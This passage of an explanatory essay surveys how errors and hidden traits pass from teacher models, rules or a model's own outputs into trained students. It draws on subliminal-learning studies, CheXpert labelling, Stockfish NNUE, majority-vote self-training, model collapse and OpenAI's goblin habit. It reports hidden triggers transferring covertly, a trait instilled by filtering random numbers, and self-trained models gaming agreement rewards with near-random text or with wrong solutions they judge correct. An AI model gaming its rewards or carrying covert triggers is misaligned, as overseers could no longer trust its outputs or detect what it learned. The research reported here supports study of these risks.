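Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched harder for transfer, using small models whose full training history is public. They counted the students whose preference became stronger than that of every control student, and measured how much those students' preference had increased.

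| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is far larger when the teacher and student are related. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability, which a builder would probably notice.

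Some of the signal in these small models was also much simpler than in GPT-4.1 nano. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

Whether the teacher and student were the same model mattered less in on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model students had no consistent advantage. The student's text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's next-word probabilities still included animal names. In a version of the training that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues removed those names. Almost no transfer remained from a Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer was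 therefore ordinary distillation of a preference visible in the teacher's probabilities.

In a handover, the risk is greatest when a company trains a new model from a copy of the old one, or has two versions of the same base model teach each other. A rule-based controller or a human driver shares no weights with the student, so the theorem gives no reason to expect this kind of inheritance from either.

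### Related traits, opposite traits and pictures

Students don't always acquire their teacher's exact trait. A teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could raise a student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Zhao and Zhong ran 900 such comparisons, and in 678 some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. In 508, at least one of those answers came from the same group, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait would understate the change.

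The student may even end up with the opposite of its teacher's opinion. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students named a cat in 42% of answers if their teacher loved cats and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. The students learned the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if it hated it.

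Amjith and colleagues used a model that processes both text and images, so they could also check whether number lists changed how it handled pictures. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated photographs moved toward the teacher's trait. They then used some of the students to interpret prompts for an otherwise unchanged image generator. With a cat student, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Colours and art styles barely appeared more often in the images, even though the students' representations had shifted toward them.

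### What a builder can learn from the data

A builder might delete every closed ramp from a teacher's driving logs, then train a copy of the teacher's original network on the rest. If the effect extends to driving, the student could still move toward the teacher's behaviour at closed ramps. The experiments here don't settle whether it would, because most of them concern simple preferences, though Dubiński and colleagues have shown that some capabilities and hidden triggers can also transfer.

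Filtering can even create a trait. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment that used uniformly random numbers and no teacher. The researchers estimated how training on each number would affect a model's favourite animal, then skipped the numbers that pushed against the animal they wanted. Training on the rest changed the model's answer. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same design, so no list of suspicious numbers would protect every student.

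Reading the data therefore reveals little, but running it through the right model can help. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable. If a prompted teacher wrote the data, the best-fitting prompt with unlimited examples is the teacher's own, because cross-entropy is lowest when a student matches its teacher exactly. In practice the search is approximate. On number lists from four animal-loving teachers, it produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector.

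The search also identified the trait in some datasets that had not changed the student. When Hu and colleagues altered how they trained the student, for example by adding meaningless tokens to its system prompt, some models that had shown no transfer acquired the trait. Finding nothing wrong with one student trained on a dataset therefore does not show that the same data are safe for the next one.

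## Replacing hand-written rules with a learned model

Hand-written rules have no weights to share with a student model, so their errors can reach the student only through their labels. The rules also always give the same sentence the same label, so the student has no noise to average out. It can correct an error only by treating the sentence like similar ones that the rules label correctly.

### Rules for reading X-ray reports

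Researchers who train networks to interpret chest X-rays need labels for hundreds of thousands of images. Radiologists have described these images in written reports. CheXpert, a set of rules that Irvin and colleagues published in 2019, turns the reports into labels for 14 categories, such as pneumonia and fractures. It looks for words on a long hand-made list, then uses grammar rules to decide whether each mention is positive, negative or uncertain. It leaves a category blank if it finds no mention.

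McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Chexpert++*, trained a language network on CheXpert's labels for 602,855 sentences to get a version that ran faster and gave probabilities. On sentences outside its training data, the network gave the same label as CheXpert's hand-written rules 99.81% of the time.

They then showed a clinician about 500 of the disagreements without revealing which system had produced which label. The clinician preferred the network's label in 60% of cases and the rules' in 27%, and rejected both in 12%.

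The network improves on the rules only slightly, because the two disagree on just 190 of every 100,000 labels. The network corrects the rules on about 114 of these and makes a new mistake on about 51, for a net gain of 63 correct labels, or 0.06% of the total. On another 23 or so, it replaces one wrong label with another. If the rules were wrong on 1% of labels, the network would repeat 863 of their 1,000 errors, an inheritance rate of 86%. If they were wrong on 5%, the rate would be 97%.

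McDermott and colleagues also had two clinicians label 540 sentences. The rules matched the senior clinician on 71.6% of the sentences and the network did on 72.0%, a difference of about two sentences. The rules are much more accurate than this in everyday use, because the test deliberately included as many rare labels as common ones. The two clinicians agreed with each other only 78.2% of the time, so some of the apparent errors are matters of opinion.

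The senior clinician then spent about three hours labelling 1,086 sentences on which the network was least certain. Less than 30 seconds of further training on these labels raised its accuracy to 79.1%. The gain was much smaller when measured against the other clinician's labels, so the network had partly learned one person's judgement. This way of choosing sentences can also miss blind spots, because it skips mistakes that the network has copied from a rule and makes confidently.

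### Which wordings the network gets right

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, trained a similar network on CheXpert's labels for whole reports and published examples of its successes and failures:

| Wording in the report | Correct label | Rules | Network trained on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cariomegaly" (cardiomegaly, misspelled) | Enlarged heart | Blank | Enlarged heart |
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | No fracture | Fracture | No fracture |
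| "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" | Edema | Edema | Uncertain |
| "heart is mildly enlarged" | Enlarged heart | Blank | Blank |
| "interval removal of PICC lines" | No device | Device | Device |

The wording in the first two rows closely resembles text that the rules handle correctly, and the network probably treated it the same way. The third row is a new error, which Smit and colleagues attribute to the words "and/or". The last two errors are inherited from the rules, which search for "the heart" and "heart size" but not for "heart" alone. The rules would leave the category blank whenever a radiologist used such a phrase, and the network would have learned to do the same.

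On 687 reports from a hospital that was not in its training data, the network scored 0.755 on F1 and the rules scored 0.743. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect system scores 1. The network got only eight more labels right than the rules, out of 9,618. It did better on negative and uncertain findings but got 22 fewer positive ones right. Against CheXpert's own labels on other reports, the network scored 0.977, which mostly measures how well it copied those labels.

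Smit and colleagues then continued training on roughly 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, plus a paraphrase of each made by translating it into German and back. The final network, CheXbert, started from a model already trained on a large amount of medical text. It scored 0.798, close to a radiologist's 0.805, and correctly labelled both of the inherited examples in the table.

CheXbert got 131 more labels right than the rules did, so the rules must have been wrong on at least 131 of the 9,618 labels, or 1.4%. If the rules had a similar error rate on single sentences, McDermott and colleagues' network inherited about 90% of the rules' errors.

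The rules were still useful for initial training. The same kind of network scored only 0.770 when trained on the radiologists' labels alone. The rules supplied many examples of the task, and training on a much smaller set of expert labels then corrected some of the rules' errors.

### From the report to the X-ray

Even a labeler that reads reports perfectly can mislabel an image, because radiologists don't mention everything that is visible. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared labels taken from reports with the judgement of radiologists who looked at the X-rays. CheXbert's advantage over the rules disappeared, with both scoring at most 0.55. VisualCheXbert, a network that reads the report but tries to predict what is in the image, scored 0.73.

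The difference was largest for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. Radiologists saw it in 253 of the 500 test cases. The rules had left this category blank for 82% of the reports that Smit and colleagues used for training, and a model that read the reports better still could not recover findings they left out.

Jain and colleagues then trained image networks on each set of labels and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the conditions, the network trained on VisualCheXbert's labels scored 0.87, and the best of the others scored 0.83.

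One network trained on the rules' labels scored 0.30 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, worse than guessing. It had learned to treat "uncertain" as positive, and the rules had assigned "uncertain" more often than "positive". When Jain and colleagues treated "uncertain" as negative instead, the score rose to 0.69, still well below the 0.85 achieved with VisualCheXbert's labels.

For several other conditions, the rules' labels were just as good for training. VisualCheXbert was clearly better than the rules at labelling lung opacity, 0.83 against 0.69, but image networks trained on the two sets of labels scored about the same, 0.91 and 0.90. One possible reason is that the image does not show how the radiologist worded the report. If a rule always fails on a certain phrase, a student model trained on the text gets a consistent error, but for one trained only on images the same error may be effectively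 random and average out.

### When several rules vote

A builder can also combine several imperfect rules. In data programming, which Alexander Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, experts write many small labelling rules. A statistical model uses how often the rules agree to estimate each rule's accuracy, without any ground truth, and combines their votes into labels for training a student model. Smit and colleagues cite work by Dunnmon and colleagues in which less than eight hours of clinicians' time produced results close to those from months or years of hand labelling.

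The estimate is simple for three rules that answer yes or no, provided their mistakes are independent. Let *a₁* be the first rule's accuracy and *A₁₂* how often the first two rules agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$A_{12}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2A_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

The other two pairs give two more equations, and combining all three gives

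$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

If each rule is right 90% of the time, any two agree on 82% of reports. The formula then gives the correct accuracy of 90%.

Now suppose that all three rules miss an enlarged heart when the report uses certain wordings, which appear in 10% of reports. On the remaining reports, each rule is right 90% of the time, as before. Their true accuracy falls to 81%, but they agree more often, on 83.8% of reports, because they all make the same mistake on reports with those wordings. The estimated accuracy therefore rises to 91%.

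The result is even more misleading if only the first two rules have the blind spot and the third is right 90% of the time on every kind of report:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| First and second rules | 81% | 91% |
| Third rule | 90% | 80% |

The estimates almost exactly swap the good rule with the two bad ones, because the good rule disagrees with the bad ones wherever they share a mistake. The bad rules also outvote it there, so the student learns the wrong label. A builder trying to improve the system might even remove the good rule.

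More unlabelled reports would not help, because the rules would agree exactly as often as they do now if the estimates in the table were the true accuracies and all mistakes were independent. A builder can include a dependence between two rules in the model if they know about it, but otherwise they need some ground truth to discover it.

### Stockfish learns from its own search

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. It searches possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards to choose a move. For years, a hand-written formula calculated the score from factors such as the placement and activity of the pieces. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network, NNUE, that could do the scoring instead.

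According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network trained on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". It learned to predict what the hand-written formula would give after a search (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, *Chess AI*, 2021). In 60,000 test games against the version with the old formula, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of about 93 Elo points, even though the network was slower than the formula and the engine could therefore examine fewer positions.

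The search made the teacher better than the formula alone. Write *V₀* for the formula's score from White's point of view and *V_d* for the score after looking *d* moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. When it is White's turn,

$$V_d(s)=\max_{s'}V_{d-1}(s')$$

where *s′* runs over the positions that White can reach in one move. On Black's turn, the maximum becomes a minimum. Suppose the formula scores a position as equal, but a search finds that White can attack the king and win a knight six moves later. The training label is then about +3 pawns. From many such labels, the network can learn to recognise an exposed king even if the formula has no term for it.

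Maharaj and colleagues call the network a "search depth multiplier". If it predicted *V_d* perfectly, an engine that used it and searched *D* moves ahead would get the same score as one that used the old formula and searched *D* + *d* moves ahead.

### Mistakes that search leaves in place

If the formula is wrong by the same amount in every position at the end of the search, the maxima and minima pass that error back unchanged. This can happen in a blocked position, where one side has extra material but no way to use it. A formula that counts the extra material as two pawns gives +2 now and +2 after 20 moves of shuffling pieces, so the student's label is also +2, although the game is a draw.

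*Neural Networks for Chess* describes a 2008 game in which the engine Rybka had extra material in a closed position against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. Rybka avoided a draw by repetition, eventually made a bad move, and lost. A model trained on Rybka's evaluations of such positions would probably have learned to overvalue them too.

Search can also stop too soon or skip the right move. Maharaj and colleagues gave Stockfish 14 a puzzle that White can win. After 77 seconds, at a nominal depth of 30, it scored the position at −2.84, and the winning first move was not among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it found the move and scored the position at +3.99. Stockfish searches less deeply after moves that seem unpromising, and this solution includes a knight sacrifice. A builder who used the shorter search to label training data would have given the student a score favoring Black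 in a position that White wins.

*Neural Networks for Chess* also compares several versions of Stockfish on positions from a game that Stockfish 8 lost to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. In one endgame that White went on to win, Stockfish 11, the last version before the network, gave White an advantage of only 0.25 pawns. Stockfish 12, the first with the network, gave 1.04.

Another position suggests an inherited error. Stockfish 8 had played a rook move that Stockfish 14 rates as a serious mistake, scoring the resulting position at +1.00 for White. Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 chose the same move, and Stockfish 12 scored it as equal. One move later, Stockfish 12 scored the position at +0.91, while Stockfish 8 still scored Black as slightly ahead. This is only one position, though, and each engine had only a few minutes on an ordinary computer. The three versions may have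 chosen the same move because the refutation was too deep for any of them to find.

### An engine that gives away its rooks

Replacing a formula can also create errors that the formula never made. In *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) built a network for Chinese chess, starting from a very simple formula that gives each piece points for the square it stands on. They warn that if every training position is roughly equal, the engine will give away two rooks and still score the position as equal. The old formula couldn't make this mistake because it subtracts the value of a missing rook in any position. The network learns what a rook is worth only if the training data include positions where one side has lost one. Tan and Watkinson Medina recommend that at least 40% of the data have a clear material imbalance.

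They also exclude positions where a capture or an attack is about to change the score, keeping a position only if a search changes the formula's score by no more than 0.7 pawns. This removes the positions where search corrects the formula most. The engine can usually resolve these positions by searching during play, and including them in the data made training much worse. Some engines trained on them sacrificed pieces for no reason.

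The network won 65% of its games against the simple formula. It also stopped falling for an opening trap in which the opponent gives up four pawns for a winning attack. Tan and Watkinson Medina write that the network no longer has such blind spots, but they tested its overall strength and did not search for blind spots systematically.

They also don't specify whether the training labels were the formula's own scores or scores after a search. A perfect copy of the formula would play exactly like it, so the labels probably included information from a search. Otherwise, the improvement would have to come from imperfect copying, which seems unlikely to teach a network to avoid a mating attack.

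### A different teacher for Stockfish

Stockfish's developers soon no longer had to rely on the old formula. Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine, learns by playing against itself, without a hand-written evaluation. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (June 2021) announced the first Stockfish network trained on Leela's data. For version 14, the Stockfish team combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

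The hand-written formula stayed in the program for a while as a faster alternative for some positions. According to a copy of the project's wiki in *SF wiki exploration*, the developers removed the formula from the code in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

By 2026, the Stockfish team was training version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which a strong Leela network had rescored. The old formula no longer supplies the labels, so any consistent mistake in them now comes from Leela. Rescoring everything with one teacher also makes it harder for different teachers' mistakes to cancel out.

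Blocked positions remained a problem well after the change of teacher. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, also from 2026, the engine evaluates fortresses (positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely) significantly better than before. The developers credit changes to the search, including one that adjusts the network's scores based on patterns found while searching. We can't tell from this whether the earlier weakness came from the old formula, Leela or the network's own limits.

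The training software also allows builders to use the results of games. As *Basic training procedure (train.py)* explains, a setting called lambda controls the mix:

$$\text{target}=\lambda\cdot\text{teacher's score}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{game result}$$

Suppose the teacher gives White an expected score of 0.9 in a blocked position, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and the game ends in a draw. With lambda at 0.7, the target is 0.78. Including the game result reduces the error from 0.40 to 0.28, but the student still learns that White is much better.

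## Training on a model's own outputs

The first Stockfish network learned from labels that included the results of a search, so it had information that the old formula lacked. A model that trains on its own answers often gets nothing extra. The basic method, pseudo-labelling, goes as follows:

1. Train a model on a small set of examples labelled with ground truth.
2. Have the model label a much larger set of unlabelled examples.
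3. Discard the labels in which its confidence is low.
4. Retrain the model on the ground truth and the remaining pseudo-labels.
5. Go back to line 2.

If the model copied its own probabilities perfectly, it would never change, so any improvement or harm has to come from a difference between how it produces the labels and how it learns from them. One such difference is rounding: a model that gives "go" 80% at closed ramps labels all of them "go", and training on those labels moves it toward 100%. A filter that requires 75% confidence keeps all of these labels. Raising the threshold to 90% removes them, but in the earlier example it would also remove the ordinary scenes, where the model's confidence was also 80%.

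### How correct neighbours repair wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that pseudo-labelling can correct errors if the model also has to give similar images the same answer. Two images count as similar if small changes, such as a shift in colour, can make them match.

Their main condition is called expansion. It requires every small group of images from one class to have a neighbourhood larger than the group itself. Write *P* for a share of the class, *V* for the group and *N*(*V*) for the group together with its neighbours. For every *V* up to a certain size,

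$$P(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P(V),\,1\},\qquad c>1$$

Suppose *c* is 3 and the model mislabels 10% of the "stop" photographs. Those photographs and their neighbours make up at least 30% of the class, so at least 20% of the class are correctly labelled neighbours of mislabelled photographs. These outnumber the mislabelled photographs, so a model that gives neighbours the same label corrects the wrong labels, just as students correct their teachers in the earlier explanation.

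Wei and colleagues also require separation, meaning that few neighbours belong to different classes. Closed ramps could violate expansion if they don't resemble anything else in the "stop" class, or separation if they resemble open ramps. In the second case, the open ramps' correct "go" labels would reinforce the mistake.

Expansion is also hard to check because it concerns all the images that could occur, and the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues illustrated this by searching all the images a generator could produce. They found close, correctly classified neighbours for misclassified images, whereas the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away.

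### Confirmation bias

When a model fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, it becomes more certain of them and harder to correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave the network the correct labels for either 500 or 4,000 images and had it label the rest.

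| Training method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels in each batch of 100 | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and the same blend of their labels, which makes it less certain of its predictions. When the network had only 500 true labels in total, a batch of 100 images contained only about one of them unless a minimum number per batch was set.

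Networks trained on the true labels alone had error rates of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore seems to have helped a network that started out fairly accurate and harmed one that didn't. (The comparison is rough, because Arazo and colleagues measured these two figures on a different set of images.)

They also tracked how certain the network was when it was wrong, by comparing its probabilities with an even spread over the ten classes. This certainty rose sharply during plain pseudo-labelling, and both remedies reduced it. However, all the datasets had roughly balanced classes, and the training included a term that pushed the network to use every class equally often, which would be the wrong target for something as rare as a closed ramp.

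*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the bias gets worse with fewer true labels and may arise mostly early in training. Adding better pseudo-labels at that stage helped most.

### Three answers and a vote

A language model can answer a question several times and train on the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability *p*. The majority of three attempts is right with probability

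$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

| Attempts in the vote | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% |

Now suppose the model retrains on the majority vote among three of its answers to each question, and then answers as accurately as that vote. After five rounds, accuracy rises from 60% to 97% on the first kind of question and falls from 40% to 3% on the second. If two thirds of the questions are of the first kind, overall accuracy rises from 53% to 66%. A builder who tracked only overall accuracy would see steady progress and miss the decline on the second kind of question.

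*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that as a model makes more attempts at each question, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is wrong. The model's answers alone aren't enough to identify those questions, because a wrong majority can be as large as a correct one.

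He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied what happens when training rewards every attempt that agrees with the majority. If *p* is now the probability of the majority answer, one complete update changes it to *p*′, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and *β* is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training takes smaller steps. He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 100%, provided that each step raises it and the majority answer never changes.

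### Language models trained on their own majority

This method can produce large gains. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without the correct answers, using each model's most common answer in 64 attempts as the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on a set of graduate-level science questions.

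The trained model's single answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote. This is possible because training repeatedly takes a new majority vote from the updated model, so what the model learns from one question can change its majority answer to another.

At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those that ground truth would have given. This happened because the wrong answers were scattered. Suppose one of ten attempts is right, two share a wrong answer and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The most common answer is wrong, but the seven scattered attempts correctly receive no reward, so 70% of the rewards are right. That figure overstates how well the method works, because the only attempts it rewards on this question are the two that share a wrong answer.

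Longer training can destroy the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on three sets of problems. At its peak, the model was roughly twice as accurate on held-out tests as before training, and early on it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers. On the largest set, of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of true answers to decide when to stop training.

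He et al. tried five ways of rewarding a model for agreement or confidence, with many settings, and nearly all of them eventually made the model worse. Their most stable version lasted about 1,000 steps. When they rewarded a model for confidence on one problem at a time, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only 3 of 25 problems.

Over 600 steps of majority-vote training, sets of 512 or more problems caused collapse, but sets of 32 or 128 did not. In one run with 32 problems, the model's original majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other tests. As with distillation on problems that the teachers failed, a model can apparently learn something useful from wrong answers.

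He and colleagues conclude that small sets are safe. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked individual problems in sets of 500 or fewer. Across three models and two of the sets, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and still could after training. They learned to solve 0.7% and became worse at 21.6%.

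The damage depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and learned 0.2% of them, yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, much as in the vote example. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8% of them.

On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer initially received about 58% of the votes. By the last third of training it received almost none, and problems that had deteriorated rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues found that the majority answer changes often at first, then stops changing before accuracy visibly falls, which provides a warning sign that can be detected without ground truth. Their remedy reduces or skips training on problems that appear at risk and gives a small reward to common minority answers. For Llama, it cut the share of problems that deteriorated from 60.2% to 28.0%.

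Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, show that a strong enough reward for varied answers can keep the correct one among a model's attempts. But if the reward treats all answers alike, it preserves their order from most to least common, so a wrong majority answer stays the majority. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right but lowered the accuracy of single attempts.

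Changing the order requires another source of information. *MS-TTRL* (2026) reports that most methods still rely on how often an answer appears. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds a second view of the data and takes the reward from something other than the current model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that pass a check with an external tool. It also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so votes are least reliable on the questions where a model has the most to learn.

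A model's own judgement can help when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote solutions, judged whether they were correct and trained on its own verdicts. Those verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to produce incorrect solutions that it judged correct, but their accuracy then recovered. The model's true accuracy on the puzzle kept rising, and a model that had already learned to follow instructions went from just over 60% to more than 80%. A less prepared model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt.

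### How rare cases disappear

A model can also write the training data for its successor, which writes the data for the next model, and so on. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that this can gradually erase unusual cases, an effect they call model collapse.

Suppose one road scene in 1,000 contains an ambulance, and each generation trains on 1,000 scenes written by the previous one. Even if every model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly, the first set has a 37% chance of containing no ambulance:

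$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

Once a training set contains no ambulances, the next model never generates one. The chance that ambulances have disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Their average frequency across many such experiments stays at one in 1,000, because ambulances become more common by chance in a few of them.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and trained each later model on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every generation's training data, the models deteriorated only slightly.

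Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that builders normally add generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. They proved what difference this makes for linear regression. If each generation replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original. If the data accumulate, batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total and adds about 1/*i*² as much error. The total is at most

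$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the original. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation.

Also in 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of data from a flawed model can prevent larger datasets from improving accuracy. This is compatible with the earlier, more reassuring result, since an error can stop growing without shrinking to zero. In 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argued that the most alarming predictions assume conditions builders can easily avoid, such as throwing away all the real data. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about what counts as collapse and which conditions are realistic.

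Keeping the original data protects rare cases that the data show correctly. If the original driving logs show cars entering closed ramps, keeping those logs preserves that mistake too.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

A habit can also become more common as models train on earlier outputs, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, increases that did not seem alarming at the time.

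With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI traced many of them to a setting that let users choose a "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The rate of goblin mentions per response was about 78 times as high in Nerdy answers as in all others.

The personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains part of this. The rest came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the answers with those words.

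OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread them further. The reward favours some answers that contain creature words, so the model uses them more often. OpenAI then uses some of the model's answers as fine-tuning data, which reinforces the habit.

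OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

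The evidence for the reward's role is strong. How much the reused answers contributed is less clear, because OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without them, and some of the rise could have come from rewards during GPT-5.5's own training. Unlike the traits in subliminal learning, this one was visible in the data, so a simple search could find it, but only if someone thought to look for mentions of goblins.

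### A weather model that kept its flattened mountains

Retraining can fail to remove an error even when new measurements come in every six hours. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues, 2025) combines a simple physics-based weather model with a learned component. The physics model divides the world into squares about 300 km wide, which flattens its mountains and gives it the wrong air pressure at the surface.

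The experiment treated ERA5 as the true weather and generated noisy observations from it at 500 locations. Software then blended these observations with short forecasts to produce analyses, estimates of the weather at each moment. Elliott and colleagues trained the hybrid on analyses made with the physics model, used it to make new analyses of the same 29 years, and retrained it on those. For comparison, they trained another copy directly on ERA5. These are the changes in the error of the resulting analyses, relative to using the physics model alone:

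| | Trained on ERA5 | Trained on the physics model's analyses | Retrained on the hybrid's analyses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Temperature at high altitude | −35.3% | −17.9% | −19.9% |
| Temperature near the ground | −46.3% | +2.4% | +13.5% |
| Surface pressure | −93% | +0.1% | +0.5% |

The pressure error stayed near 17.5 hPa through both rounds of training, compared with 1.3 hPa for the copy trained on ERA5. The hybrid could therefore have learned the correct pressure, but its training data never contained it. The observations didn't fix this because the blending software treats the forecasts as having no consistent bias.

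Retraining brought a small further gain for temperature at high altitude, where the first round had helped, but made the results worse near the ground, where the first round had done slight harm. In forecasts more than one to three days ahead, both hybrids trained on analyses beat the copy trained on ERA5 for most variables. Part of that advantage came from smoother forecasts, which lower the average error by leaving out some of the weather's real variation.

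Elliott and colleagues suggest correcting the pressure bias while blending in the observations, or giving the hybrid the real terrain as an input. Either change would add information that more retraining cannot supply.

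## Correcting an inherited policy with real outcomes

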